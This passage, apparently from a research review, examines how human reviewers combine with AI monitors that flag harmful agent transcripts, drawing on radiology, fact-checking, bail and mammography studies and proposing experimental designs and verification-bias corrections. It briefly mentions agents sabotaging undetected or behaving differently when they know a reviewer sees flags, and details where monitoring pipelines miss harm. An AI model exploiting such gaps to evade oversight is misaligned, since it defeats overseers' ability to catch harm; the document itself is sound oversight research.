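| All items, Gemini's subtasks | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

With assistance, raters' overall accuracy hardly changed, but they were much less likely to be right where the model was wrong. Unaided raters recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans for AI agents, compared with 81.2% for raters given Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9% for those given Gemini's subtasks. The researchers didn't randomly assign raters to these conditions, so some of the difference may reflect differences between the groups. Still, a manager who looked only at overall accuracy would have approved Gemini's subtasks, even though raters using them were less likely to correct the model's errors independently.

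### Radiologists who counted the same X-ray twice

The experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight, also shows how overlapping information can make accurate advice harmful. The 227 radiologists examined chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. They measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five specialists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test.

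The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.85. An ideal combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own assessment would have reached 0.88. Yet showing radiologists the AI's predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Clinical history, which the AI did not use, reduced their average error by 4%. The specialists who set the standard had also read the history, so radiologists who saw it may have been more likely to agree with them.

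The radiologists did not simply ignore the AI, since seeing its predictions moved their estimates 18% closer to them. This helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but made their judgements worse when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of how radiologists update their beliefs:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from own reading)

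The strength of the evidence is a likelihood ratio, as in the previous section. An ideal reasoner would set b and d to 1 and count only what the AI's prediction adds to their own reading. In the best-fitting model, b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI little weight relative to their own view. They also treated its prediction as independent of that view, although both came from the same X-ray.

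Giving the AI too little weight wastes information but can't by itself make its advice harmful. Radiologists who gave their own reading full weight and made only this mistake would move in the right direction, but not far enough. Treating the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading can move them in the wrong direction. Suppose 20% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist sees a shadow that usually leads the AI to predict 70%, but this time the AI predicts 40%. The radiologist becomes more confident that the patient has the condition because 40% is above 20%, when they should become less confident because the AI usually predicts 70% for such a shadow.

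Agarwal and colleagues estimate that in 22% of assessments, treating the AI's evidence as independent of the radiologist's own moved the radiologist's judgment in the wrong direction. In those cases, AI assistance increased the average error by about 4 percentage points. In another 25%, where they expected assistance to help, it reduced the error by 9.5 points. A smaller increase in the remaining half cancelled out most of that gain. When they calculated the best way to divide the work, they assigned most cases to either a radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI.

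The AI was an image classifier from 2019, and a modern monitor that gives written explanations may affect people differently. The overlap problem remains, though, because a monitor and a reviewer usually read the same transcript. Clinical history suggests that one remedy is to give reviewers relevant evidence the monitor did not have, such as server logs showing what the agent's commands actually did.

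### Teams checking published research

Finding errors in a scientist's code is closer to transcript review, because the checker must search a long record without knowing what kinds of mistakes to look for. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team seven hours to check a published social science paper. Human-only teams could not use AI, and AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked. AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT without reading the paper, data or code themselves.

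| Average result | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the paper's results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

A major error was one that could affect the paper's claims. Human-only teams found more than twice as many of these as AI-assisted teams, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006). AI-assisted teams found more minor errors, but that difference could easily be due to chance. With major and minor errors combined, human-only teams found an average of 2.70 and AI-assisted teams 2.14, but these totals don't show how much of the loss was in major errors.

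The AI-led teams were not a true AI-alone arm, because people still wrote the prompts and could run ChatGPT's code. The experiment therefore could not have established synergy. On major errors, however, AI-assisted teams did worse than people alone, which counts against both augmentation and synergy.

The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, and Brodeur and colleagues call the AI-led result a lower bound on what AI could do. Current models are far more capable, so that result is a poor guide to a monitor's performance now. The loss among AI-assisted teams may be more likely to persist with newer models if it came from people searching less carefully, but the experiment did not test this. Participants also earned nothing extra for finding errors, which may have tempted them to leave the work to ChatGPT.

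### Giving people the cases where the AI is unsure

An organisation can also let the AI decide the cases where it is confident and send the rest to people. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. They studied it as a method of amplified oversight, which uses AI to help people supervise AI systems that may exceed human abilities. The task was to decide whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models was accurate.

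In one fact-checking test, combining an AI with people achieved synergy, meaning the combination was more accurate than either alone. The AI searched the web and rated each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid ratings that agreed with the most common one. It was right on 87.7% of sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

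The gain is small because people were about 11 points better than the AI on only 15% of the sentences, which adds 1.6 points overall. The researchers chose the 62% cutoff because it gave some of the best results on the same sentences, so the gain might be smaller on new ones. However, the combination also beat the AI alone at a range of other cutoffs.

Jain and colleagues then varied what people saw about the uncertain sentences. Search results and quotations from sources, shown without the AI's reasoning or verdict, worked best. This evidence raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and did not lower it where the AI was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% unaided). When people saw the AI's verdict together with its reasoning or its confidence, they relied on it too much and did worse than unaided people where it was wrong. Showing the verdict alone did no clear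 harm. Two opposing AI arguments neither helped nor hurt, perhaps because people ignored them.

When raters saw quotations and search results, their majority vote on the uncertain sentences was right 84.5% of the time, and overall accuracy rose to 91.3%. By a later round, the same pool of raters' unaided accuracy had risen with practice from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer helped. Showing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence now made people less accurate overall. Dividing the sentences by confidence still worked, with an overall accuracy of 90.3%. A test of reviewers in their first week may therefore favour a display that makes them less accurate a few months later.

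### How informative the AI's confidence is

Dividing cases this way depends on the AI's confidence being lower when it is wrong. Sensitivity measures this, and here means the area under the ROC curve for telling the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones by its confidence. A value of 0.5 means that the confidence is uninformative. Calibration, which means that answers given with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, isn't enough. An AI that is right on 66% of cases and reports 66% confidence on all of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers to check.

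*Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity Improves AI-assisted Decision Making* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) varied the AI's metacognitive sensitivity while keeping its accuracy fixed. In the experiment, 110 people judged which colour of dot was most common in a moving display. They answered, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own answer.

| AI's accuracy | Sensitivity of its confidence | People's accuracy before | People's accuracy after |
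|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

People did little better than the AI alone when its confidence was uninformative, but beat it by 12 points when its confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly. An AI that was right 55% of the time was as helpful as one that was right 66% of the time, because people could tell when to ignore it. They still missed some of the possible gain. If their errors were unrelated to the AI's, they would have reached about 84% accuracy by following the 66% AI exactly when it was right.

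Unlike most transcript reviewers, the participants saw the correct answer after each of 100 trials, which gave them an unusually good chance to learn what the AI's confidence meant. An organisation choosing between two monitors should still measure how well each one's confidence predicts its mistakes, because pairing reviewers with the more accurate monitor may give worse results.

Sensitivity may also explain why Shi and colleagues had less success than the DeepMind researchers. On their safety tasks, sensitivity was 0.73 for Sonnet's stated confidence, 0.68 for Gemini's, and 0.64 for agreement among the raters. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better single source. People and models made different mistakes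 on these tasks, but the rules did not reliably pick the one that was right.

### When the monitor chooses what people see

Most of these experiments gave people advice on every case. A gatekeeping monitor also selects the cases reviewers see, which changes what augmentation and synergy mean.

Augmentation, where the combination beats the reviewer alone, is easy to achieve in the running example because nobody can read all 100,000 transcripts. A reviewer who read 1,079 of them at random would see about one harmful transcript, while the same reviewer catches 60 among the 1,079 that the monitor flags. The useful comparison is between the combination and the monitor alone.

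When the monitor acts as a gatekeeper, the reviewer can only remove flags, so the pipeline can't have a higher hit rate than the monitor alone. Accuracy, the measure used in most of the experiments above, is no better as a test when harm is so rare. The pipeline makes about 90 errors in 100,000 transcripts, and a monitor that never flagged anything would make only 100.

A fairer test compares false accusations at the same hit rate. With a higher threshold, the same monitor flagged 60 harmful transcripts and 240 harmless ones. If the organisation acted on those flags without review, it would catch as many harmful transcripts as the pipeline does, but make 240 false accusations instead of about 50. The pipeline therefore achieves synergy, but it requires 1,079 reviews.

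That result depends on the reviewer's skill. At the same hit rate, the combination's advantage would disappear if the reviewer wrongly confirmed more than 24% of the harmless flagged transcripts. Reviewers who did as well as the programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' experiment, with a hit rate of 49% and a false-alarm rate of 26%, would confirm about 39 harmful transcripts and 260 harmless ones. The monitor alone, at its higher threshold, would catch more harmful transcripts and wrongly flag fewer harmless ones. Reviewers would probably be stricter in a queue where harm is less common than errors were in that experiment, but adding a reviewer still might not improve on the monitor alone.

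The test also assumes that catching 60% is enough for the organisation. At its original threshold, the monitor alone would catch 20 more harmful transcripts than the pipeline and produce about 950 more false accusations. That would be worthwhile if a miss were more than about 47 times as bad as a false accusation. But if misses were that bad, the reviewer should also confirm more of the doubtful cases, which would bring the pipeline's hit rate closer to the monitor's.

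Overlapping errors also have a different effect when the monitor acts as a gatekeeper. When either party can raise an alarm, shared misses are harmful because they cancel the benefit of a second look. Behind a gatekeeper, the reviewer never sees the transcripts the monitor misses, so it doesn't matter whether the reviewer would have missed them too. The harm comes from shared false alarms, because if whatever made the monitor suspicious of a harmless transcript also misleads the reviewer, the reviewer will confirm the flag.

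The DeepMind experiment is the closest to a monitoring pipeline, because the AI's confidence determined which sentences people saw. But it sent people the cases where the AI's confidence was low, whereas a gatekeeper sends those it rates most suspicious. Both leave out the AI's confident mistakes. The published accuracy figures imply that the fact-checker made about 236 errors, about 125 of them on sentences where its confidence was high. More than half of its errors never reached a person, so better reviewers could not have corrected them. Shi and colleagues warn of the same problem in dividing safety cases by confidence.

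The finding that people do best with evidence and no verdict is also harder to apply to a gatekeeper, because a transcript's place in the queue already reveals the monitor's verdict. Agarwal and colleagues propose dividing cases between radiologists and AI, but they similarly caution that people may change how difficult they expect a case to be once they know an AI chose it for them.

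## Experiments that separate the monitor's effect from the reviewer's

A gatekeeping monitor affects a reviewer's results by selecting which transcripts the reviewer reads, and also because the reviewer knows that each one was flagged as suspicious. Comparing the whole pipeline with an unaided reviewer measures both effects together, so an experiment has to vary them separately.

### The minimum design

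In a basic experiment, the monitor alone, reviewers alone and reviewers who see the monitor's results all judge the same set of transcripts, for which the correct verdicts are known. The experimenter also withholds some of the monitor's results at random and replaces others with wrong ones.

| Comparison on the same transcripts | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Reviewer with monitor, against reviewer alone | How much the monitor's results help or harm the reviewer |
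| Reviewer with monitor, against monitor alone | What the reviewer adds to the monitor |
| Flag shown, against flag withheld at random | The effect of seeing the flag, apart from the monitor's choice of transcripts |
| Wrong result shown, against no result shown | How far the reviewer follows the monitor's mistakes |

When an experiment withholds the monitor's result, reviewers must be able to distinguish this from the monitor not flagging the transcript. If both cases appear as a blank space, the reviewer will take a withheld flag as a sign that the transcript is harmless, and the experiment will measure the effect of a wrong clearance instead of the effect of having no monitor result. Marking withheld results with a label such as "no monitor result" avoids this.

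These experiments need deliberately wrong monitor results because a monitor tends to make its own mistakes on confusing transcripts. Reviewers would do worse on those transcripts even without the monitor, so their low accuracy there doesn't show that the monitor misled them. Assigning the wrong results to transcripts at random removes this difference in difficulty.

However, reviewers can easily dismiss a flag on an obviously harmless transcript, so random false flags may mislead them less than the monitor's own false flags do. Too many wrong results will also teach reviewers to distrust the monitor. Added false flags are unlikely to cause this in the running example, where more than nine in ten flags are already false. Added wrong clearances are more likely to, because only 20 of the 98,921 unflagged transcripts are harmful. In live work, a deliberately wrong clearance could also let real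 harm through, so this part of the experiment should use old transcripts that people have already dealt with.

A factorial design combines every level of one factor with every level of another. Suppose an evaluator crosses the truth about each transcript with the monitor's result, and the reviewer from the running example confirms these invented shares:

| Transcript | Flag shown | No result shown | "Not flagged" shown |
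|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 75% | 70% | 50% |
| Harmless | 5% | 4% | 1% |

The reviewer's d′, a measure of how well they tell harmful transcripts from harmless ones, is about 2.3 in every column, so the monitor's result changes only how strict the reviewer is. A wrong clearance lowers the reviewer's hit rate by 20 percentage points, while a wrong flag raises the false-alarm rate by only one point.

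In the queue of 1,079 flagged transcripts, this reviewer would confirm 60 harmful ones with the flags showing and 56 without them. Showing the flags adds four catches and about ten false confirmations. The rest of the monitor's contribution comes from choosing the transcripts, so an organisation worried about automation bias could hide the flags and lose few catches, if it mixed in enough unflagged transcripts to stop reviewers from guessing which ones were flagged.

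Detecting such small effects requires a lot of data. If each condition uses different transcripts, the evaluator needs about 1,250 harmful ones per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 75%. Having the same reviewers judge the same transcripts in both conditions reduces this number but creates other problems.

### Order and memory

In a crossover design, each reviewer works both with and without the monitor. This prevents differences in skill between two groups of reviewers from looking like an effect of the monitor. Half the reviewers should start with the monitor and half without it, so that practice and tiredness affect both conditions equally.

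Even when the order of sessions is balanced, a reviewer who has worked with the monitor may learn what it looks for and keep looking for it in a later unaided session. Reviewers who start unaided haven't had the chance to learn this, so any such learning improves only the unaided results and makes the monitor seem less useful. The evaluator can check for this by comparing aided and unaided results from each reviewer's first session only, which uses half the data but avoids carry-over.

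Reviewers may also remember a transcript they have already judged. Radiology studies usually leave several weeks between the two readings for this reason. That may not be enough for transcripts, since one in which an agent deletes a customer's database is probably easier to remember than one mammogram among hundreds. It is safer to show each reviewer each transcript only once and assign the conditions at random, so that different people see each transcript in each condition.

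A third option is to ask for an unaided verdict, reveal the monitor's result and let the reviewer revise it, as in the experiment with Danish physicians. This shows which verdicts the monitor changed, but the second verdict also comes after more time, and people may defend a view they have already stated. The results therefore apply best to pipelines that ask for a verdict before revealing the monitor's result.

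### Reviewers and cases are both samples

If ten reviewers each judge the same 200 transcripts, their 2,000 verdicts provide much less evidence than 2,000 independent verdicts would, because one careless reviewer affects 200 of them and one confusing transcript affects ten. Radiologists deal with this through multi-reader multi-case (MRMC) analysis, which treats both the readers and the cases as samples from larger populations. *Tutorial on Reader Study Designs and MRMC Analysis* (Gallas, 2022), a seminar from the US Food and Drug Administration, lists comparisons of images with and without computer assistance as one use of the method.

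For a design in which every reviewer judges every case both ways, the uncertainty in the monitor's average effect is approximately

variance = (variance between reviewers ÷ number of reviewers) + (variance between cases ÷ number of cases) + (remaining variance ÷ number of reviewer–case pairs)

"Variance between reviewers" here means how much the monitor's effect differs from one reviewer to another. Suppose the effect has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between reviewers and 20 between transcripts, with a residual standard deviation of 40. With ten reviewers and 200 transcripts, the 95% confidence interval is about ±4.5 points. An analyst who treated all 2,000 verdicts as independent would get about ±2 points, and would wrongly count a 3-point improvement as clear evidence that the monitor helps.

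Using 2,000 transcripts would reduce the margin from 4.5 points to about 3.3, but getting it below about 3.1 would require more than ten reviewers. An organisation that employs only ten reviewers and wants to know about those ten alone can leave out the first term, but then its results don't apply to reviewers it hires later.

Improvements in real experiments can be as small as two or three percentage points. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a multi-reader multi-case study in which AI raised radiologists' sensitivity from 83% to 86% and their specificity from 77% to 79%.

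### Where a person adds or loses accuracy

An average can hide that a person helps on some cases and does harm on others. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; updated August 2026) presents a way to measure the person's contribution at each level of the AI's confidence.

Suppose an AI gives a calibrated probability x that a statement is true. An AI that decides alone by choosing the more likely answer is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). When x is 0.2, for example, it calls the statement false and is right 80% of the time. V(x) is the probability that a person who sees x decides correctly. The person improves accuracy where V(x) is above max(x, 1 − x) and reduces it where V(x) is below.

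To estimate V(x), the researchers asked 1,501 people recruited online to judge 30 statements each, based on material from Wikipedia. Participants could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied the probabilities without internet access, and the researchers calibrated them against the known answers.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | AI alone | Person who sees the probability | Person's contribution |
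|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | −3 points |
| 50% | 50% | 62% | +12 points |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | +7 points |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | −2 points |

Overall, participants were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. These averages are close because participants improved accuracy a lot when x was between 0.33 and 0.69 but reduced it outside that range. Someone who weighed the evidence correctly would overrule the AI only when their own evidence justified it, so on average they could never do worse than the AI. The losses therefore show that participants relied too little on the AI when it was confident.

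### Testing five policies

An organisation that knows V(x) can predict how well different ways of dividing the work will perform without testing each one. The estimated curve was roughly convex, bending upwards at both ends. With a curve of this shape, people do better when they see the exact probability for each statement than when they see only the average for a group of statements.

The researchers made predictions for five policies, then tested those predictions on new participants. Each person judged eight statements under each policy, in random order. The conclusions were the same when the analysis used only the first policy each person encountered.

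| Statements the AI decides alone | What people see about the rest | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| x below 0.33 or above 0.69 | The exact probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| x below 0.39 or above 0.68 | Only that 57% of them are true | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| None | The exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| None | One of three probabilities: 24%, 57% or 81% | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| None | Only that 65% of them are true | 67.3% | 68.9% |

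Every measured result was within 1.6 percentage points of its prediction. The best policy beat the AI alone by 1.6 points, which is what human judgement added. Showing people the AI's probability on the statements left to them added only 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. In this task, people and AI helped each other mainly by handling different statements.

V(x) was a good guide to which policy to choose, but it overestimated how much the AI's advice helped when people made every decision. The method predicted that showing people the AI's exact probability would improve accuracy by 6.2 points, but the actual improvement was 3.5. The prediction was slightly too high for people who saw the probability and slightly too low for people who didn't, so the two errors added up.

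### Faulty updating and reduced effort

The researchers then estimated how many of the participants' mistakes came from combining evidence badly. They built a statistical classifier that used only the AI's probability and the probability each participant reported after seeing it. The classifier was right 75.3% of the time, while participants were right 73.3% of the time across both stages. Participants had all the classifier's information and perhaps more, so with perfect reasoning they would have been at least as accurate. The gap of about 2 points is 7.7% of their errors, so at least that share came from faulty updating. The true share could be much higher, because the classifier can't recover evidence that participants had already misjudged.

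Most of the faulty updating came from overconfidence. When participants said a statement was definitely false, it was true 29% of the time. In a model of how they combined the evidence, correcting their excessive trust in their own research raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their distrust of the AI raised it by 0.1. This analysis was not part of the registered plan and relies on extra assumptions. Its result also differs from that of the earlier experiment with radiologists, who gave the AI too little weight but did not overrate their own readings. An organisation should find out which mistake its reviewers make, because advice to trust the monitor more won't fix overconfidence.

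People also worked less hard when they saw the AI's probability. They used outside sources for 63% of statements, compared with 69% when they didn't see it, and spent about 45 seconds on each statement instead of 48. The drop was largest where the AI was confident. The loss of effort made their own evidence only slightly less accurate overall, but on statements the AI rated below 25% likely to be true, it alone would have given the right answer 2.7 percentage points less often.

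### When V(x) depends on the policy

These predictions assume that V(x) is the same under every disclosure policy. They therefore assume that a person told "50%" does equally well whether the AI is uncertain about that statement or has given the average for a group of statements.

This assumption fails if the person and the AI have the same evidence. Suppose half the statements in a group are true, and both the person and the AI would be certain about every one. A policy that tells the person only that half are true gives x = 0.5, but the person will still be right every time. If the evidence on each statement is evenly balanced, x is also 0.5, but the person will be right half the time. V(0.5) would then be 1 under one policy and 0.5 under the other.

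The experiment showed a mild version of this problem. When people didn't see the AI's probabilities, they did better than predicted, probably because the statements that were easy for the AI were also easy for them. After controlling for whether the statement was true, the correlation between their assessments and the AI's was only 0.13 to 0.20. A monitor and a reviewer who read the same transcript probably share more evidence, so the assumption is riskier in oversight.

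The experiment always presented the AI's view as a probability. A monitor might instead show a red warning label, and reviewers may respond differently to the label than to an equivalent number.

Accuracy is a poor measure when harm is rare, so an oversight team would also have to replace it with one that counts misses more heavily. The method allows this as long as the new measure also depends only on x.

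### What a stronger model would change

The researchers used the same V(x) to estimate results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026. With web search, the model correctly classified 86.4% of 5,000 sampled statements. The best policy would still give people 13.9% of the statements, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o. This would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. Letting people decide every statement after seeing the model's probability would lower accuracy to 83.0%.

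The researchers did not run a new experiment with people using this model, so these figures assume people would respond to its probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. That assumption is less certain because this model can search the web and may find the same evidence as they do. Errors in the answer key also become a problem at this level of accuracy. The researchers examined 20 of the model's apparent errors and found that 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels. A predicted human contribution of less than half a point is too small to measure with such labels.

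### Randomising what a judge sees

Fact-checkers can compare every decision with an answer key, but a judge who requires bail doesn't find out what the person would have done if released without paying. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for evaluating such decisions and applies it to an experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin.

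The experiment used the Public Safety Assessment, an algorithm that rates an arrested person's risk from their age and criminal record. A fixed formula turns its scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond (release without a deposit). The researchers randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation in each case. They analysed 1,891 first arrests. They counted a decision as wrong if the judge imposed cash bail on someone who would not have committed a new crime on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who then committed a new crime.

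The second kind of error is directly observable, but the first isn't. This is the selective labels problem, in which the decision itself determines which outcomes the researchers can see. Randomisation offers a way round it. Everyone who would not reoffend receives either unnecessary bail or a correct release, so

share given unnecessary bail + share correctly released = share who would not reoffend

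Random assignment makes the right-hand side equal in the two groups, apart from chance. If showing the recommendation increases correct releases, it must reduce unnecessary bail by the same amount.

Suppose each group contains 1,000 people. The judge correctly releases 600 without the recommendation and 620 with it. The recommendation therefore prevents 20 unnecessary bail decisions, whether 700 or 800 people in each group would have stayed out of trouble if released. Researchers can therefore calculate the difference in total errors without knowing the total in either group.

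Seeing the algorithm's recommendation affected the judge's decisions. In counts from the 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues, the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge couldn't see it and 75.5% when the judge could. But the judge imposed cash bail in about a quarter of cases either way, and the error rate did not change significantly. Measuring only agreement would have shown that the judge was using the algorithm, but not that this failed to improve the decisions.

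Ben-Michael and colleagues could set limits on how well the algorithm would have done alone, even though the experiment had no condition in which it decided alone, because its error rate can differ from the judge's only where the two disagree. The outcome is known when the judge released someone for whom the algorithm recommended bail, but not when the judge imposed bail and the algorithm recommended release. For those cases, the researchers calculated the best and worst possible results. They made up only 7% to 9% of the total, which kept the limits narrow enough to be useful.

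The algorithm alone would have imposed substantially more unnecessary bail than the judge. It recommended bail in 36% of cases, compared with the judge's 25%. These results come from interim data covering about 40% of the cases in the trial, and the researchers present them as an illustration of the method.

The same approach could work for reviewers who allow or block an agent's actions before they happen. A reviewer who blocks an action can't observe what it would have done, just as a court that sets bail can't observe what the defendant would have done if released unconditionally. The organisation could show reviewers the monitor's flag for a random half of the actions, then compare the harm from allowed actions in the two halves. The agent must not know whether the reviewer saw a flag, since it might behave differently.

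The method also assumes that harm from an allowed action comes to light, but in oversight an agent's sabotage might go unnoticed for months and count as a correct release. Another assumption is that seeing a recommendation in one case doesn't affect the next decision. A reviewer who sees a flag early in an agent's run will be more suspicious of its later actions, so the organisation should assign whole runs, rather than single actions, to one condition. Even then, the reviewer may learn from the monitor over time.

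### MASAI measured the whole screening procedure

Two large mammography studies show what researchers can and can't attribute to the AI or to the radiologists in real screening. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. According to Lund University, the AI sorted mammograms by risk to determine whether one or two radiologists would read them, and it marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

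*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* gives the counts. Interval cancers are cancers that doctors find after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

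| Result | With AI | Standard procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of these cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial randomised women, so the higher detection is good evidence that the AI procedure as a whole found more cancers. The procedure also reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

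Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have appeared as interval cancers. Some may have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. Finding these cancers still raises the measured sensitivity, because each one adds to both the cancers found and the total.

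The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from the AI and how much came from the radiologists. The marks might have helped, radiologists might have paid more attention to mammograms that the AI rated as high-risk, or both. A trial with four groups (sorting only, marks only, both, and neither) would separate the effects of sorting and marks. It still wouldn't show how many cancers the AI found that the radiologists would have missed, because their unaided verdicts on the same mammograms would be unknown.

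The ScreenTrustCAD study, also in Sweden, did collect both verdicts. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the AI as an independent third reader, with the two radiologists making their first judgements without seeing its results. Any mammogram with a high enough AI score went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This design shows which reader first spotted each cancer, but not how radiologists behave when they can see the AI's marks.

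### PRAIM recorded each step

Germany's PRAIM study recorded how radiologists responded to an AI during routine breast cancer screening. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and at least one of them used the AI for 260,739 of the women.

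The AI tagged mammograms it classified as clearly normal. If a radiologist judged a mammogram to be normal but the AI had classified it as highly suspicious, a "safety net" displayed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

| Step in the AI group | Number | Share of the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| AI rated the mammogram highly suspicious | 3,959 | |
| Radiologist judged it normal and saw the alert | 2,233 | 56% |
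| Radiologist accepted the alert | 1,077 | 48% |
| Doctors recalled the woman for more tests | 541 | 50% |
| Tests found cancer | 204 | 38% |

This record gives much better evidence about individual cases than MASAI does. In each of the 204 cancers, a radiologist had called the mammogram normal, the AI flagged it, and the radiologist changed the verdict. Both were necessary for that change, since the radiologist had missed the cancer and the AI could not recall a patient itself.

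At most 204 cancers were found only because of the safety net. A second radiologist also read each mammogram, and suspicion from either one was enough for a joint discussion. The other radiologist may therefore already have spotted some of these cancers. The counts don't show how often this happened, so they don't establish Eisemann and colleagues' claim that these cancers would otherwise have been missed.

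The first verdict is also an imperfect baseline for unaided performance. Radiologists could see the "normal" tags in their worklist, so they could infer something about a mammogram from a missing tag. They also knew the safety net might catch a mistake, which could have made them less careful on the first reading.

The counts also don't measure how well radiologists judged the alerts. Radiologists rejected 1,156 alerts, and the researchers had not yet followed those women for long enough to know how many had cancer. If 20 did, radiologists accepted alerts for 91% of the cancers that the safety net flagged, but if 100 did, the figure falls to 67%.

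The "normal" tags provide some evidence about the opposite kind of AI error. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among 154,891 mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal. If no radiologist had read those mammograms, the screening would have missed all 20.

The software also calculated tags for the control group, but didn't show them to the radiologists. Those radiologists found 25 cancers among the 107,164 mammograms that would have been tagged "normal", nearly twice the rate in the AI group. Seeing the tag may have led radiologists in the AI group to overlook cancers. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged mammograms, compared with 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. But the difference in detection rates is only borderline significant because there were so few cancers, and the groups weren't randomly assigned.

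Radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each mammogram, often after seeing how it had tagged the image. Some used it to get through the mammograms tagged "normal" quickly, then switched to other software for the rest. Cancers were therefore more common among the mammograms read without AI. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this by giving more weight to radiologists and kinds of mammogram that appeared in both groups. After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.3 to 1.7 for the difference.

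The 204 cancers that followed an accepted alert come to about 0.8 per 1,000 women, so the safety net could account for most of that difference. The interval is wide enough that the safety net could also account for all of the difference or less than half. A future study could settle this by recording every step, as PRAIM did, and randomly choosing whether the first radiologist sees the alert. To protect patients, the software could send each withheld alert to another radiologist before the woman receives her result.

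## Estimating the harmful cases that were never flagged

In the PRAIM study, radiologists also read the mammograms that the AI had tagged as normal, so the study could count cancers the AI had missed. When reviewers read only the transcripts a monitor flags, every harmful case they find is one the monitor caught, so its hit rate on the reviewed transcripts is always 100%.

Checking some of the unflagged transcripts doesn't remove the distortion. Suppose people who never make a mistake check all 1,079 flagged transcripts in the running example and a random tenth of the 98,921 unflagged ones. They find the 80 harmful transcripts that the monitor flagged and about two of the 20 it missed. The monitor's measured hit rate is 80 out of 82, or 98%, although the true rate is 80%.

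Statisticians call this verification bias, which arises when a test's result affects which cases get a definitive check. The bias also makes the monitor's false-alarm rate look too high, at 9% instead of 1%, because the checked transcripts include only a tenth of the harmless ones the monitor didn't flag.

Verification bias does not affect precision, because calculating precision requires only flagged cases. This also makes precision easy to measure. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on using AI-labelled data in regressions, observes that validations usually report precision even though missed cases do more damage to the results. Medical researchers have often overlooked verification bias too. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major journals.

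### The Begg and Greenes correction

Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. Alonzo (2014), in *Verification Bias*, derives it from Bayes' rule:

hit rate = P(harmful | flagged) × P(flagged) ÷ [P(harmful | flagged) × P(flagged) + P(harmful | unflagged) × P(unflagged)]

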